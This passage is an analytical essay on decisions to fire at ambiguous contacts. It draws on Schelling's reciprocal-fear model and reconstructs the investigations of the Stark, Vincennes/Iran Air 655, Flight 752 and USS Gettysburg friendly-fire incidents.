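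Separate crews tend to make different mistakes, while identical software repeats the same mistake wherever the same conditions arise. If an airliner's faulty transponder misleads the software on one ship, it may mislead every ship along the route, so a second ship's report of the same threat is not independent confirmation. The software may make no more errors on average than human crews, but its errors will come in clusters. One correction can also fix every copy, provided someone finds the fault in time.

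A setting that works in one place can fail in another because the base rate of threats is different. According to the Defense Science Board, the Army operated Patriot largely automatically and trained its crews to trust the software, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, almost everything in the sky was friendly.

### When both sides are afraid

So far the contact's behaviour has not depended on the captain's, but it does when two armed parties are watching each other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small risk of attack into a large one. The version reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a man who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may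 shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

In Schelling's first model, each party gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. Each also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, and both know these chances. If the chance is 20% for each, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both choose to hold back. If it is 80% for even one of them, both choose to attack. The tipping point of 50% comes from the same comparison of losses as the firing threshold.

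This result contradicts the intuition that two parties' fear of each other will keep growing. Either the original risk is large enough to make someone attack, or both parties can see that it isn't and have nothing further to fear.

The multiplication appears once the two sides depend on imperfect warning systems. Such a system may miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. A side that feels more threatened will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other side then has more to fear, so it accepts weaker evidence too.

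How far the chances of attack rise depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each responds to a one-point rise in the other's chance of attacking with a half-point rise in its own. An initial rise of one point then grows to about 1.3 points. If each responds with 0.9 of a point, it grows to more than five. If each matches the other's rise in full, this simple model has no stable level. Schelling's stability condition is that the product of the two responses must be less than one.

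At sea, precautions can look like preparations for an attack. A crew that points its guns at an approaching boat and tracks it with fire-control radar may only want to shorten its reaction time. But the Sanremo handbook lists both aiming weapons and illuminating a target as signs of hostile intent, and the boat's crew can see or detect them.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that in simulated nuclear crises between AI models, Anthropic's model Claude wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as positioning for a first strike. Claude still did not predict its opponent's most dramatic escalation.

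Schelling's main remedy is to reduce the advantage of shooting first. If two gunfighters were both sure to live long enough to shoot back, neither would have much reason to draw early. Similarly, a ship that can survive a first hit loses less by waiting. Schelling also thought that a rich country might benefit from paying for its opponent's warning system, since the opponent's false alarms endanger both countries. But he noted that some improvements in warning systems could cause more false alarms.

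### What the numbers leave out

The calculations above use a known base rate, which a crew rarely has. Suppose the captain knows only that between one contact in 50 and one in 5,000 is hostile. After a cue with a likelihood ratio of 50, the probability of an attack could be anywhere from 1% to just over 50%, a range that includes the 42% threshold. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), a paper on first strikes when some possible opponents are unknown, examines when one answer is right for every starting probability that fits the available information. No answer meets that condition here. Another approach in the literature is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. A captain who did that with 400 sailors at risk would fire on every possible airliner, because 290 deaths are fewer than 400.

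Likelihood ratios can also change because attackers adapt. If half of all attackers approach at high speed and 1% of harmless boats do, speed has a likelihood ratio of 50. Once attackers learn this, most will slow down and sail like fishermen. If only 5% still approach fast, the ratio falls to 5, and a fast boat has only about a 1% chance of being hostile. A captain who responds by treating slow boats as suspicious will endanger real fishermen. Schelling also mentions a third party that provokes a war between two others through an act whose source is unclear. The evidence of an attack may then be genuine but point to the wrong attacker.

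Expected-loss arithmetic can't settle which losses to count or how much weight to give them. Anderson (2004), in *Clauswitz and the ghost in the machine of war*, asked whether Posner's kind of calculation should count the consequences for everyone or only for one's own side. As the table shows, counting each foreigner as a tenth of a sailor lowers the threshold from 42% to 7%. Adding the risk that a false alarm will start a war raises it again, perhaps by a lot.

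As L_miss grows without limit, the firing threshold falls towards zero, so an official who wants to strike first can lower the threshold by describing a worse disaster, without any new evidence that an attack is coming. *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) quoted a parody of Posner's argument in which an attack from the moon had a probability of five in a billion but would end civilisation and all life on Earth.

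## The investigations of the Stark and the Vincennes

The 37 deaths in the threshold calculation were aboard the Stark, whose crew held fire on an Iraqi jet in May 1987. The 290 deaths were aboard an Iranian airliner that the crew of the Vincennes shot down in July 1988. Naval investigators reconstructed both events almost minute by minute. The Vincennes investigator listed the Stark attack among the reasons the ship's captain fired.

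Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980. From 1984 both attacked merchant ships to damage each other's trade, while American warships patrolled the same waters as neutrals.

### Eleven minutes on the Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp finished his report on the attack in June 1987, and the U.S. Navy (2018) later released a copy with many passages blacked out. He found that the crew had known about the Iraqi jet, a Mirage F-1, for about an hour before it attacked. An American radar plane was tracking it, and another ship relayed its position. At about 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, stopped in the combat information centre, the room where a warship's crew gathers sensor reports and decides whether to fire. He told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge there, to watch the jet closely because Iraqi jets had recently been flying further south.

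The ship's own radar picked up the jet at 20:58. An article on the attack from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, adds some ranges and radar details to Sharp's chronology:

- **21:02.** An operator told Moncrief that the jet would pass within four nautical miles. The jet's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds.
- **21:03.** With the jet 43 miles away, the operator asked to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief said, "No, wait."
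- **21:05.** The jet turned towards the ship at 32.5 miles. Nobody in the combat information centre noticed.
- **21:07.** The pilot fired an Exocet anti-ship missile from about 22 miles. A lookout saw a bright light and took it for something on the surface. Moncrief now noticed the turn and sent for the captain, whom nobody could find.
- **21:08.** The Stark made its first radio call to the jet, and the pilot fired again.
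- **21:09.** Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart.

The Stark never fired a weapon or turned to bring its weapons to bear. The technician who operated a fire-control radar and the close-in gun had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and not come back. Nobody was working the weapons-control console. The ship's second-in-command, who had come in on routine business, was sitting in its chair, and an ensign who went to start the console up had to ask him to move.

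Moncrief's team had assumed that the jet would fly past and were getting ready to record its details for a routine report. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. The base rate for an attack on the Stark was therefore very low, and until the jet turned, Moncrief was probably right to think it was harmless.

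Even when a low probability of attack is a good reason not to shoot, it is a poor reason to stay silent, because a radio call takes little effort and can produce better evidence. The jet came within an Exocet's nominal range of 38 miles about a minute after Moncrief said to wait. Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had met a similar Iraqi jet. The destroyer's crew asked the pilot to identify himself when he was 39 miles away, turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the Coontz. One encounter can't establish that the preparations deterred him, but they left the crew ready if he had attacked.

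The Iraqi pilot also seems to have made an identification error. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he believed his target was inside an exclusion zone declared by Iran, where Iraq treated every ship as hostile. American officials said tracking data put the Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside it. On his account, then, he attacked the ship because of its status, which he judged from its location without establishing its identity. If that account is true, he attacked by mistake in the same encounter in which the Stark's crew failed to recognise the threat.

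### What changed after the Stark

In a passage that the U.S. Naval Institute quotes, Sharp found the rules of engagement sufficient for the Stark to defend itself "without absorbing the first hit". He blamed the captain, who had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership", and a team whose readiness against air attack "had disintegrated".

The U.S. Naval Institute's article accepts that Brindel had the authority to act but adds: "Authority, however, does not equal expectation." Before the attack, the American command in the Gulf worried mainly about mines and political incidents, and shooting down a near-ally's jet would have been a serious incident. The staff officer who briefed the Stark's crew on the rules had said a deliberate attack was unlikely, though he warned of an indiscriminate one. A crew that hears such a briefing and then sees Iraqi jets fly past every day may learn to hold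 fire more thoroughly than it learns the rules.

Brindel and Moncrief received reprimands and left the Navy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, Admiral Frank Kelso, who decided their punishment, listed mitigating factors, including that the attack came from a source the Navy considered unlikely to be hostile. Brindel, who had to retire at a lower rank, complained in an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Didn’t Go ‘High Enough’* that investigators had not examined his superiors.

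Within days of the attack, Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded the American ships in the Gulf, said they were on heightened alert but the rules had not changed. "We are not out here to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately," he said (The Press, *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident*, 1987).

The rules did change later that year. In an endorsement included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that the new rules clarified commanders' authority to protect their ships when someone showed hostile intent. Commanders were told that they did not have to wait to be fired on and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their people. In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice telling all aircraft in the region to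 listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves. It warned that aircraft that failed to answer or flew in a threatening way could be at risk.

This was largely a change of emphasis. The standing order for the Gulf contained the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack" both when the Stark sailed and when the Vincennes did. The change was in what a captain could expect to happen to him and his crew if he waited too long.

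The rules changed again in April 1988, after a day of fighting in which American forces sank or badly damaged several Iranian vessels. Until then, a captain could manoeuvre to deter an attack on a neutral merchant ship, but could fire only to defend American ships. President Reagan now allowed American ships to fire on Iranian warships that they caught making such attacks. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), a retired admiral who directed the Navy's history office, calls this an even more aggressive expansion of the rules.

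### The fight with the boats

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, a senior officer on the staff of US Central Command, investigated the airliner's destruction. His report's account of 3 July 1988 begins with a surface fight, in which the American ships started firing four minutes before the airliner took off. Times here are in Greenwich Mean Time, three hours behind the ships' clocks.

The Vincennes had arrived in the Gulf in May on short notice, carrying Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced radar and combat system. Its crew had been warned that Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and military aircraft shared. Iran had bought its F-14 fighters from the United States before the 1979 revolution. The crew had also heard that intelligence officers expected some kind of attack over the 4 July weekend. On 2 July the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery had fired a warning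 shot at Iranian gunboats attacking a Danish merchant ship.

Early on 3 July the Montgomery's crew saw gunboats approach a Pakistani ship and later heard explosions. The Vincennes sent its helicopter to look. At 06:15 the helicopter's crew reported that one group of boats had fired at them, and described flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. Captain William Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, headed for the boats at high speed with the Montgomery.

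At 06:39 Rogers asked for permission to fire. The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, first asked whether the boats were leaving. Rogers's crew replied that they were closing, and his superiors gave permission. Both ships opened fire at 06:43. The crews treated the boats' approach as hostile intent and the shots at the helicopter as a hostile act.

### Seven minutes in the air

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late. It was an Airbus A300 with about 290 people aboard, and its route ran almost directly over the Vincennes. The ship's computer tapes recorded what Aegis measured. The table compares those measurements with what the crew said or did at the time, or recalled in testimony.

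| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude and speed | What the crew did, reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet | Labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy", as orders required for anything leaving Iran |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 feet, 303 knots | Sent the first radio warning |
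| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots | The supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet, about 350 knots | Told Less that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away; an officer suggested a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Rogers held fire; one operator recalled that a descent had begun |
| 06:53 | 15 | 11,000 feet, over 370 knots | Told Rogers that the aircraft was descending; an air controller recalled 7,700 feet |
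| 06:54:05 | Under 12 | About 12,400 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turned the firing key; the supervisor recalled 7,800 feet and 445 knots |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The first missile left; the officer at the air-warfare console recalled 6,000 to 7,000 feet at about this point |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hit |

Everyone on board died. At 07:19 the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14.

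The aircraft climbed continuously in the recorded data. The crew's successive warnings gave its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet, and some addressed it as an Iranian fighter.

Rogers had told Less that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited because his electronic sensors had picked up no radar signals from a fighter. He also had real reasons not to wait past about 10 miles. Iranian Maverick missiles could reach up to 13 miles, and his own missiles became less effective at close range. He waited almost until the last window of opportunity, as the argument about waiting recommends, but the evidence that reached him in the last half-minute was false.

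### How a climb became a descent

The identification of the Airbus as an F-14 began with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that queries an aircraft's transponder by radio and reads the code it returns. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Airbus returned Mode III code 6760 for the whole flight, but the supervisor saw Mode II code 1100 on a separate display. The ship had intelligence linking that code to Iranian F-14s.

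According to Fogarty, when the supervisor selected the airliner over Bandar Abbas, his equipment began listening for replies from that area. The listening area did not move with the airliner unless he moved it by hand, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals much further than normal. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could therefore have answered the query, and the supervisor attributed the answer to the airliner.

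No comparable equipment fault explains the reports that the aircraft was descending. The most insistent came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed details of aircraft to the officers in command, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. He testified that he used every gap on the voice circuit to keep the commanders from forgetting the aircraft during the gunfight, and towards the end he was yelling.

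Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Someone convinced an F-14 is attacking expects it to dive, so he perceives or reports a dive. The specialists thought stress and fixation on the task contributed.

This is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed and were explaining a single case whose outcome they knew. Their explanation remained a hypothesis, which the Navy's later research on stress took up. Fogarty also allowed for simpler errors. The coordinator might have read out distances, which fall as an aircraft approaches, and listeners might have mistaken them for altitudes. Memory also played a part, since the 7,800 feet that several men remembered matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds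 after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling.

Cox offers another explanation, a mix-up over track numbers. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another ship, and 4474 passed to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support, because it shows that an operator briefly selected a track numbered 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. But the system seems to have dropped that track before the reports of descent reached Rogers, and Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link between the ships. The reused number may explain the false speed better than the false descent.

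Whatever caused the error, nobody checked it. Rogers had moved responsibility for the air picture to a trusted officer sitting beside him, which left a less experienced officer at the air-warfare console, working largely as an operator. The trusted officer had a display that would have shown the aircraft's climb. He explained afterwards that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screens that Rogers watched could not display altitude as it changed.

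Three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. If all four reports came from what one person said on the circuit, Rogers had one piece of evidence and could easily have counted it as four.

### Testing the captain's reasons

Rogers gave Fogarty 16 considerations. The table combines those that overlap, adds the Iranian patrol plane that his air-warfare adviser mentioned, and shows how well each one distinguished an attacker from an airliner.

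| Reason | Was it true? | What it was worth |
|---|---|---|
| F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, and officers had warned of attacks that weekend | Yes | It raised the chance of an attack somewhere, but Crowe wrote that holidays "inevitably" brought such warnings |
| Iranian fighters had flown during the fighting on 18 April | Yes | A relevant precedent, from one day |
| The aircraft did not answer | Yes | Little: the crew's briefing had said that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency |
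| It was closing on a steady bearing | Yes | Little: the ship was a mile from the centre of the airway |
| It was off the airway's centreline | Yes, by just over three miles | Very little: the airway extended ten miles to each side |
| It was lower than most airliners | Yes | Little: it had just taken off for a short flight |
| It gave off no radar signals | None that the ship detected | Little: an F-14 can fly with its radar off, and the ship could easily miss an airliner's weather radar |
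| It was speeding up | Yes, but the crew overstated the speed | Little: airliners speed up as they climb |
| An Iranian patrol plane was in a position to guide an attack | Yes | Some, though its crew had answered a challenge and promised to stay away |
| F-14s could attack ships | Possibly | It mattered only if this was an F-14; Cox writes that no intelligence confirmed the modification |
| It sent an F-14's military code | No | It would have been strong evidence of a military aircraft |
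| It was descending and moving into an attack position | No | It would have been the strongest evidence of an attack |

Rogers also mentioned that nobody could identify the aircraft by sight and that his missiles worked less well inside 10 miles. Both facts made it harder to wait, but neither was evidence of what the aircraft was going to do.

Nearly every true item in the table that concerned the aircraft itself would also be true of an ordinary airliner leaving Bandar Abbas late for Dubai. The two items that could have distinguished an attacker from an airliner were false. A long list of reasons can seem like a strong case even when most of them would apply equally to a harmless aircraft.

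The pilot's silence mattered a great deal. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency, since he was climbing and had to talk to two groups of controllers. If he did hear the warnings, he might not have known they were for him, because they did not clearly identify which aircraft the ship was calling. The ship could not easily call the controllers instead, because it had one suitable radio, and changing that radio's preset frequencies could take more than an hour.

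Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways pilot had followed an American frigate's instruction to turn and almost collided with another airliner.

### Would the errors have mattered?

The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the last report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this one item was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it in much the same way.

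Crowe defended Rogers by arguing that the false reports made no difference. If he was right, the accurate information was enough to lead the Vincennes to shoot down an airliner and kill 290 people, and the same circumstances could recur whenever an airliner took off during a fight. Crowe also observed that an attacker might disguise itself by using a civilian code or flying inside an airway. The Gulf orders similarly warned that a suicide attacker would probably look normal until the end. By that reasoning, hardly anything an airliner ordinarily does counts as evidence that it is harmless, so its pilot has to answer the radio or turn away.

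Fogarty thought altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the combat system's data. This offers only limited support for automation. The system had measured the climb correctly, but it could not identify the type of aircraft, and under the crew's orders its label for the airliner was "unknown assumed enemy". Crist later ordered that guidance corrected.

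The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, had his crew aim a fire-control radar at the aircraft and got no reaction. According to Fogarty, Carlson judged it was no threat because of its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals, and past experience. He noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the patrol plane. Two of his crew had identified the aircraft as an airliner and said they had told the officer in charge, who did not recall hearing this.

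Cox, writing thirty years later, goes further and says that Carlson concluded it was an airliner but kept quiet because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had a better picture. Fogarty's version supports only the weaker claim that Carlson saw no threat. Either way, a crew with less capable equipment read the altitude correctly. The comparison is not quite fair to Rogers, though, because the aircraft was crossing Carlson's path but heading for Rogers. Rogers's ship was also in a gunfight, with a jammed forward gun and equipment falling off the desks as it turned hard at 30 knots.

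### Did the Vincennes seek the fight?

Critics of Rogers begin their accounts earlier that morning. Cox reports that Rogers had repeatedly lobbied Less for a more active role and that his ship had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser". On 3 July he moved 50 miles from his assigned station, and the squadron commander ordered him back. When his helicopter reported gunfire, he turned round again and crossed into Iranian waters. Other American captains in the area thought his own aggression had got him into trouble.

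The ship's position became a separate scandal. Crowe told reporters that the Vincennes had been in international waters, and later admitted that this was wrong. The Navy had deleted the ship's true position from the first public version of Fogarty's report. The fuller version that the U.S. Department of Defense released states that the ship entered Iran's territorial waters during the engagement.

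The rules did not make this automatically unlawful, because they allowed a ship to pursue an attacker into territorial waters while the attacker remained an imminent threat. Rogers said he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards him, and Fogarty found that he had applied the rules correctly. Cox thinks the boats had probably fired only a warning burst at the helicopter, and writes that Less did not know where the Vincennes was when he approved the attack. Defenders can reply that gunboats had attacked a merchant ship the day before, and that a massed attack by small boats could seriously harm a cruiser's crew.

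The criticism is serious even if every shot at the boats was lawful. The surface fight made an attack from the air more likely, took up Rogers's attention and put his ship almost under an airway. A test of what a captain reasonably believed when he fired does not cover the earlier decisions that put him in that position.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had "acted in a prudent manner" on the information and time he had, and that no American had been negligent or culpable. He held Iran partly responsible because it had let an airliner fly near a battle. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. Crist had issued a mild administrative censure to one officer, but the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. The Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his tour of duty.

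Brindel's career ended after the Stark failed to defend itself against a real attack, whereas Rogers received a medal after the Vincennes shot down an airliner it had mistaken for an attacker. The cases differ, because Sharp found that the Stark was badly unprepared, while Fogarty found that the Vincennes's crew was mostly well trained. Still, another captain comparing the two outcomes could reasonably conclude that holding fire was the greater risk to his career.

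### The Navy as its own investigator

Crist appointed both Sharp and Fogarty to investigate ships under Central Command, where Fogarty himself worked, and then reviewed their findings. This arrangement makes it easier to examine a petty officer's testimony than a general's orders, as Brindel complained. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. But his report contains most of the evidence that critics have used against the crew, and the tapes are much harder to dispute than the opinions about blame.

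The investigation is valuable because those tapes let Fogarty trace how a code from one place became attached to an aircraft in another. They also helped him find specific remedies, such as making the listening area follow the selected aircraft and displaying altitude on the large screens.

The investigations can't establish how often such errors happen. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. Crews may have misread codes or altitudes in some of those encounters too, but the aircraft went on their way and nobody reconstructed the data. Dividing one shootdown by 150 challenges would not give a useful error rate, since Fogarty investigated this encounter because it had ended in disaster.

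Dozens of Iranian military aircraft had come close enough for a challenge, yet Iran's last confirmed air attack on a ship had been on 2 February. This suggests that even a real F-14 was much more likely to turn away than to attack, at least on a day without a battle.

### Iran's case

Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner deliberately. Fogarty rejected the charge, and President Reagan accepted the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The recordings support Fogarty on this point, since the crew called the aircraft an F-14 on the radio before they fired and reported an F-14 destroyed afterwards. Cox writes that Iranians still regard the shootdown as deliberate and as a war crime.

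The United States apologised and offered to compensate the victims' families. In May 1989 Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. Iran argued that the United States had broken two civil aviation treaties, the Chicago Convention of 1944 and the Montreal Convention of 1971. The United States objected that the court had no jurisdiction.

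The two governments settled in February 1996, so the court never decided whether a captain's honest mistake about hostile intent excuses the state he serves, or whether it matters that his ship was in the other country's waters. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, at $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. It expressed deep regret but did not accept legal liability.

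## Shootdowns since 2020 and what recurs in them

Iranian, American and Kuwaiti forces have all shot down harmless aircraft since 2020 while expecting or facing an attack. This suggests that faults peculiar to the Vincennes's equipment, such as an IFF listening area that stayed over the airport after the airliner had left, were part of what went wrong there but not the main cause.

### Flight 752

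On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike near Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general. At about 02:00 on 8 January, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran expected the United States to retaliate, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran, but it left the airspace over the city open.

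Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's main international airport at 06:12 with 176 people aboard. The times below come from Iran's official reports. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the work of a team of Canadian civil servants with access to classified intelligence, accepts them:

- **06:13:56.** The operator of a launcher west of the city classified the airliner as a threat. He apparently took it for a cruise missile.
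- **06:14:19.** By Iran's account, he tried to report the target to his coordination centre. The centre's recordings do not contain the message.
- **06:14:39.** Having heard nothing back, he fired.
- **06:15:09.** He fired again, 13 seconds after the cockpit recorder had picked up the first explosion.
- **06:18:23.** The airliner crashed, killing everyone aboard.

After moving a launcher of this kind, the crew has to realign the system. Iran's investigators said this crew had left it misaligned by 105 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from an airport south-east of the launcher, but on the operator's screen it would have seemed to approach from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

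Even an aircraft that really was approaching from there could easily have been an airliner. Thirty flights had used the airport since midnight, including arrivals from Najaf, in Iraq, and from Doha, and no American missile had come. But the commander of Iran's missile forces, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times and told every unit to be vigilant. The operator therefore judged how likely a missile was partly from other people's false alarms.

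Hajizadeh also said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but according to Iran's own timeline the operator fired 43 seconds after classifying the target and 20 seconds after calling for instructions. If a cruise missile would have killed 20 people and the alternative was an airliner with 176 people aboard, the threshold formula would have required him to be about 90% sure the target was a missile before firing.

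Iranian procedure also required the operator to have explicit orders before firing, according to GBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). If no order came, he was supposed to hold fire, but he could still launch without one, so the safeguard depended on his own judgement.

### One operator or a whole system?

Iran's final report, published in March 2021, attributed the shootdown to the misalignment, the lost message, the misidentification and the unauthorised launch. It treated the military's conduct as outside its remit. The Government of Canada agreed that the operator had probably misidentified the airliner, and found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. It put much more of the blame on his superiors, who had set up launchers beside a working airport and missed a 105-degree error.

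The most informative disagreement is about the flights that left safely. Nine took off before Flight 752 that morning, four of them after 04:54, when Iran says the crew moved the launcher and misaligned it. Iran also says the launcher was then on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 departed. If so, Flight 752 was the first departure the crew could have tracked with the launcher misaligned.

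The Canadian team thought it likely that the launcher had been working all along. In that case the earlier departures would also have appeared in the wrong place, and the operator had probably asked his commanders about them, giving the commanders several chances to notice the error. The misalignment alone would then not have been enough to cause a shootdown, and the loss of contact with the commanders probably explains why he fired on this flight and not the earlier ones.

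The team found no evidence for Hajizadeh's suggestion that jamming had cut the link. It thought an overloaded network or overworked staff more plausible, but couldn't confirm that the operator had ever tried to call.

Both governments had a stake in how the shootdown was explained. Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents and was preparing to demand compensation, while Iran had denied for three days that a missile was involved and had let bulldozers clear the crash site. But one of Canada's criticisms rests on Iran's own account. According to that account, Iran's military rated the risk of misidentifying a flight from this airport as low before the missile attack, and rated it low again after the shootdown, even taking into account what had happened.

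In 1988 Admiral Fogarty held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly near a battle. In 2020 Iran again let civilian flights operate within range of nervous gunners, who this time belonged to Iran's own forces.

### The Gettysburg's missing jets

The cruiser USS Gettysburg carries Aegis, as the Vincennes did. In December 2024 it directed air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On 21 December the carrier's jets made the group's first attack on the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who had been firing at ships there. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

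At 23:25 Greenwich Mean Time (22 December in the Red Sea), as jets were returning to the carrier, the crew of the Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18 they had identified as a Houthi cruise missile. The jet's two airmen thought at first that the missile was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, and both survived. About a minute later, the ship fired at another F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. According to Marine Corps Times, the ship's crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who had the power to halt the firing, gave no order to do so for almost five minutes.

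The crew's mistake came from two false beliefs. Observers on the Gettysburg thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed. They also assumed that IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working. If both beliefs had been true, an unidentified object flying towards the carrier would probably have been a missile.

The broken IFF made a useful test misleading. Suppose a working system gets a reply from 99 friendly jets in 100 and never gets one from a missile. A missile is then 100 times as likely to be silent as a friendly jet. If the system has failed, both are silent, so silence doesn't help the crew tell them apart. A crew that doesn't know about the failure will still treat silence as strong evidence of a missile.

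The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that other sources of information had failed too. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. The group's radar plane had radar trouble. The Link 16 data link had been unreliable for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening.

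The crew also had little opportunity to learn the carrier's plans. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its officers took no part in planning the attack on Yemen. During the evening, commanders reassigned some of the returning strike jets to hunt drones. The captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to voice concern.

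Several sailors told investigators that the IFF system failed often, but those on duty during the shooting did not know it had failed. Investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. Telling crews to trust their screens would have helped on the Vincennes, whose combat system had measured the airliner's climb correctly, but would have done harm on the Gettysburg.

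### "Reasonable" or "responsible"

The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025. Press quotations of the main finding against Hodges differ by one word. Breaking Defense and the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quote it as calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", while The War Zone has "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy's own summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), doesn't settle which wording is correct because it does not mention the captain's decision. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak "backup on the cruiser" and poor cohesion across the group.

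"Reasonable" seems more likely, since two outlets printed it. The word matters because lawyers ask whether a commander's belief in a threat was reasonable, and an officer can be irresponsible in many ways unrelated to that test.

Both versions include "nor prudent", whereas Fogarty had found that Captain Rogers of the Vincennes acted prudently on the information and time he had. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges on all the information available to him, and held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew beforehand. That standard is more demanding because it covers decisions made hours or weeks before the shot, and Rogers might well have failed it.

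It is unclear what happened to Hodges as a result. He left the ship on 30 January 2025, and several news outlets reported that the Navy had relieved him. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes a routine ceremony with the new captain "relieving" Hodges, which is the Navy's ordinary word for a handover. The Navy blacked out the names and punishments in the investigation. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, publicly accepted some blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

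### Three jets over Kuwait

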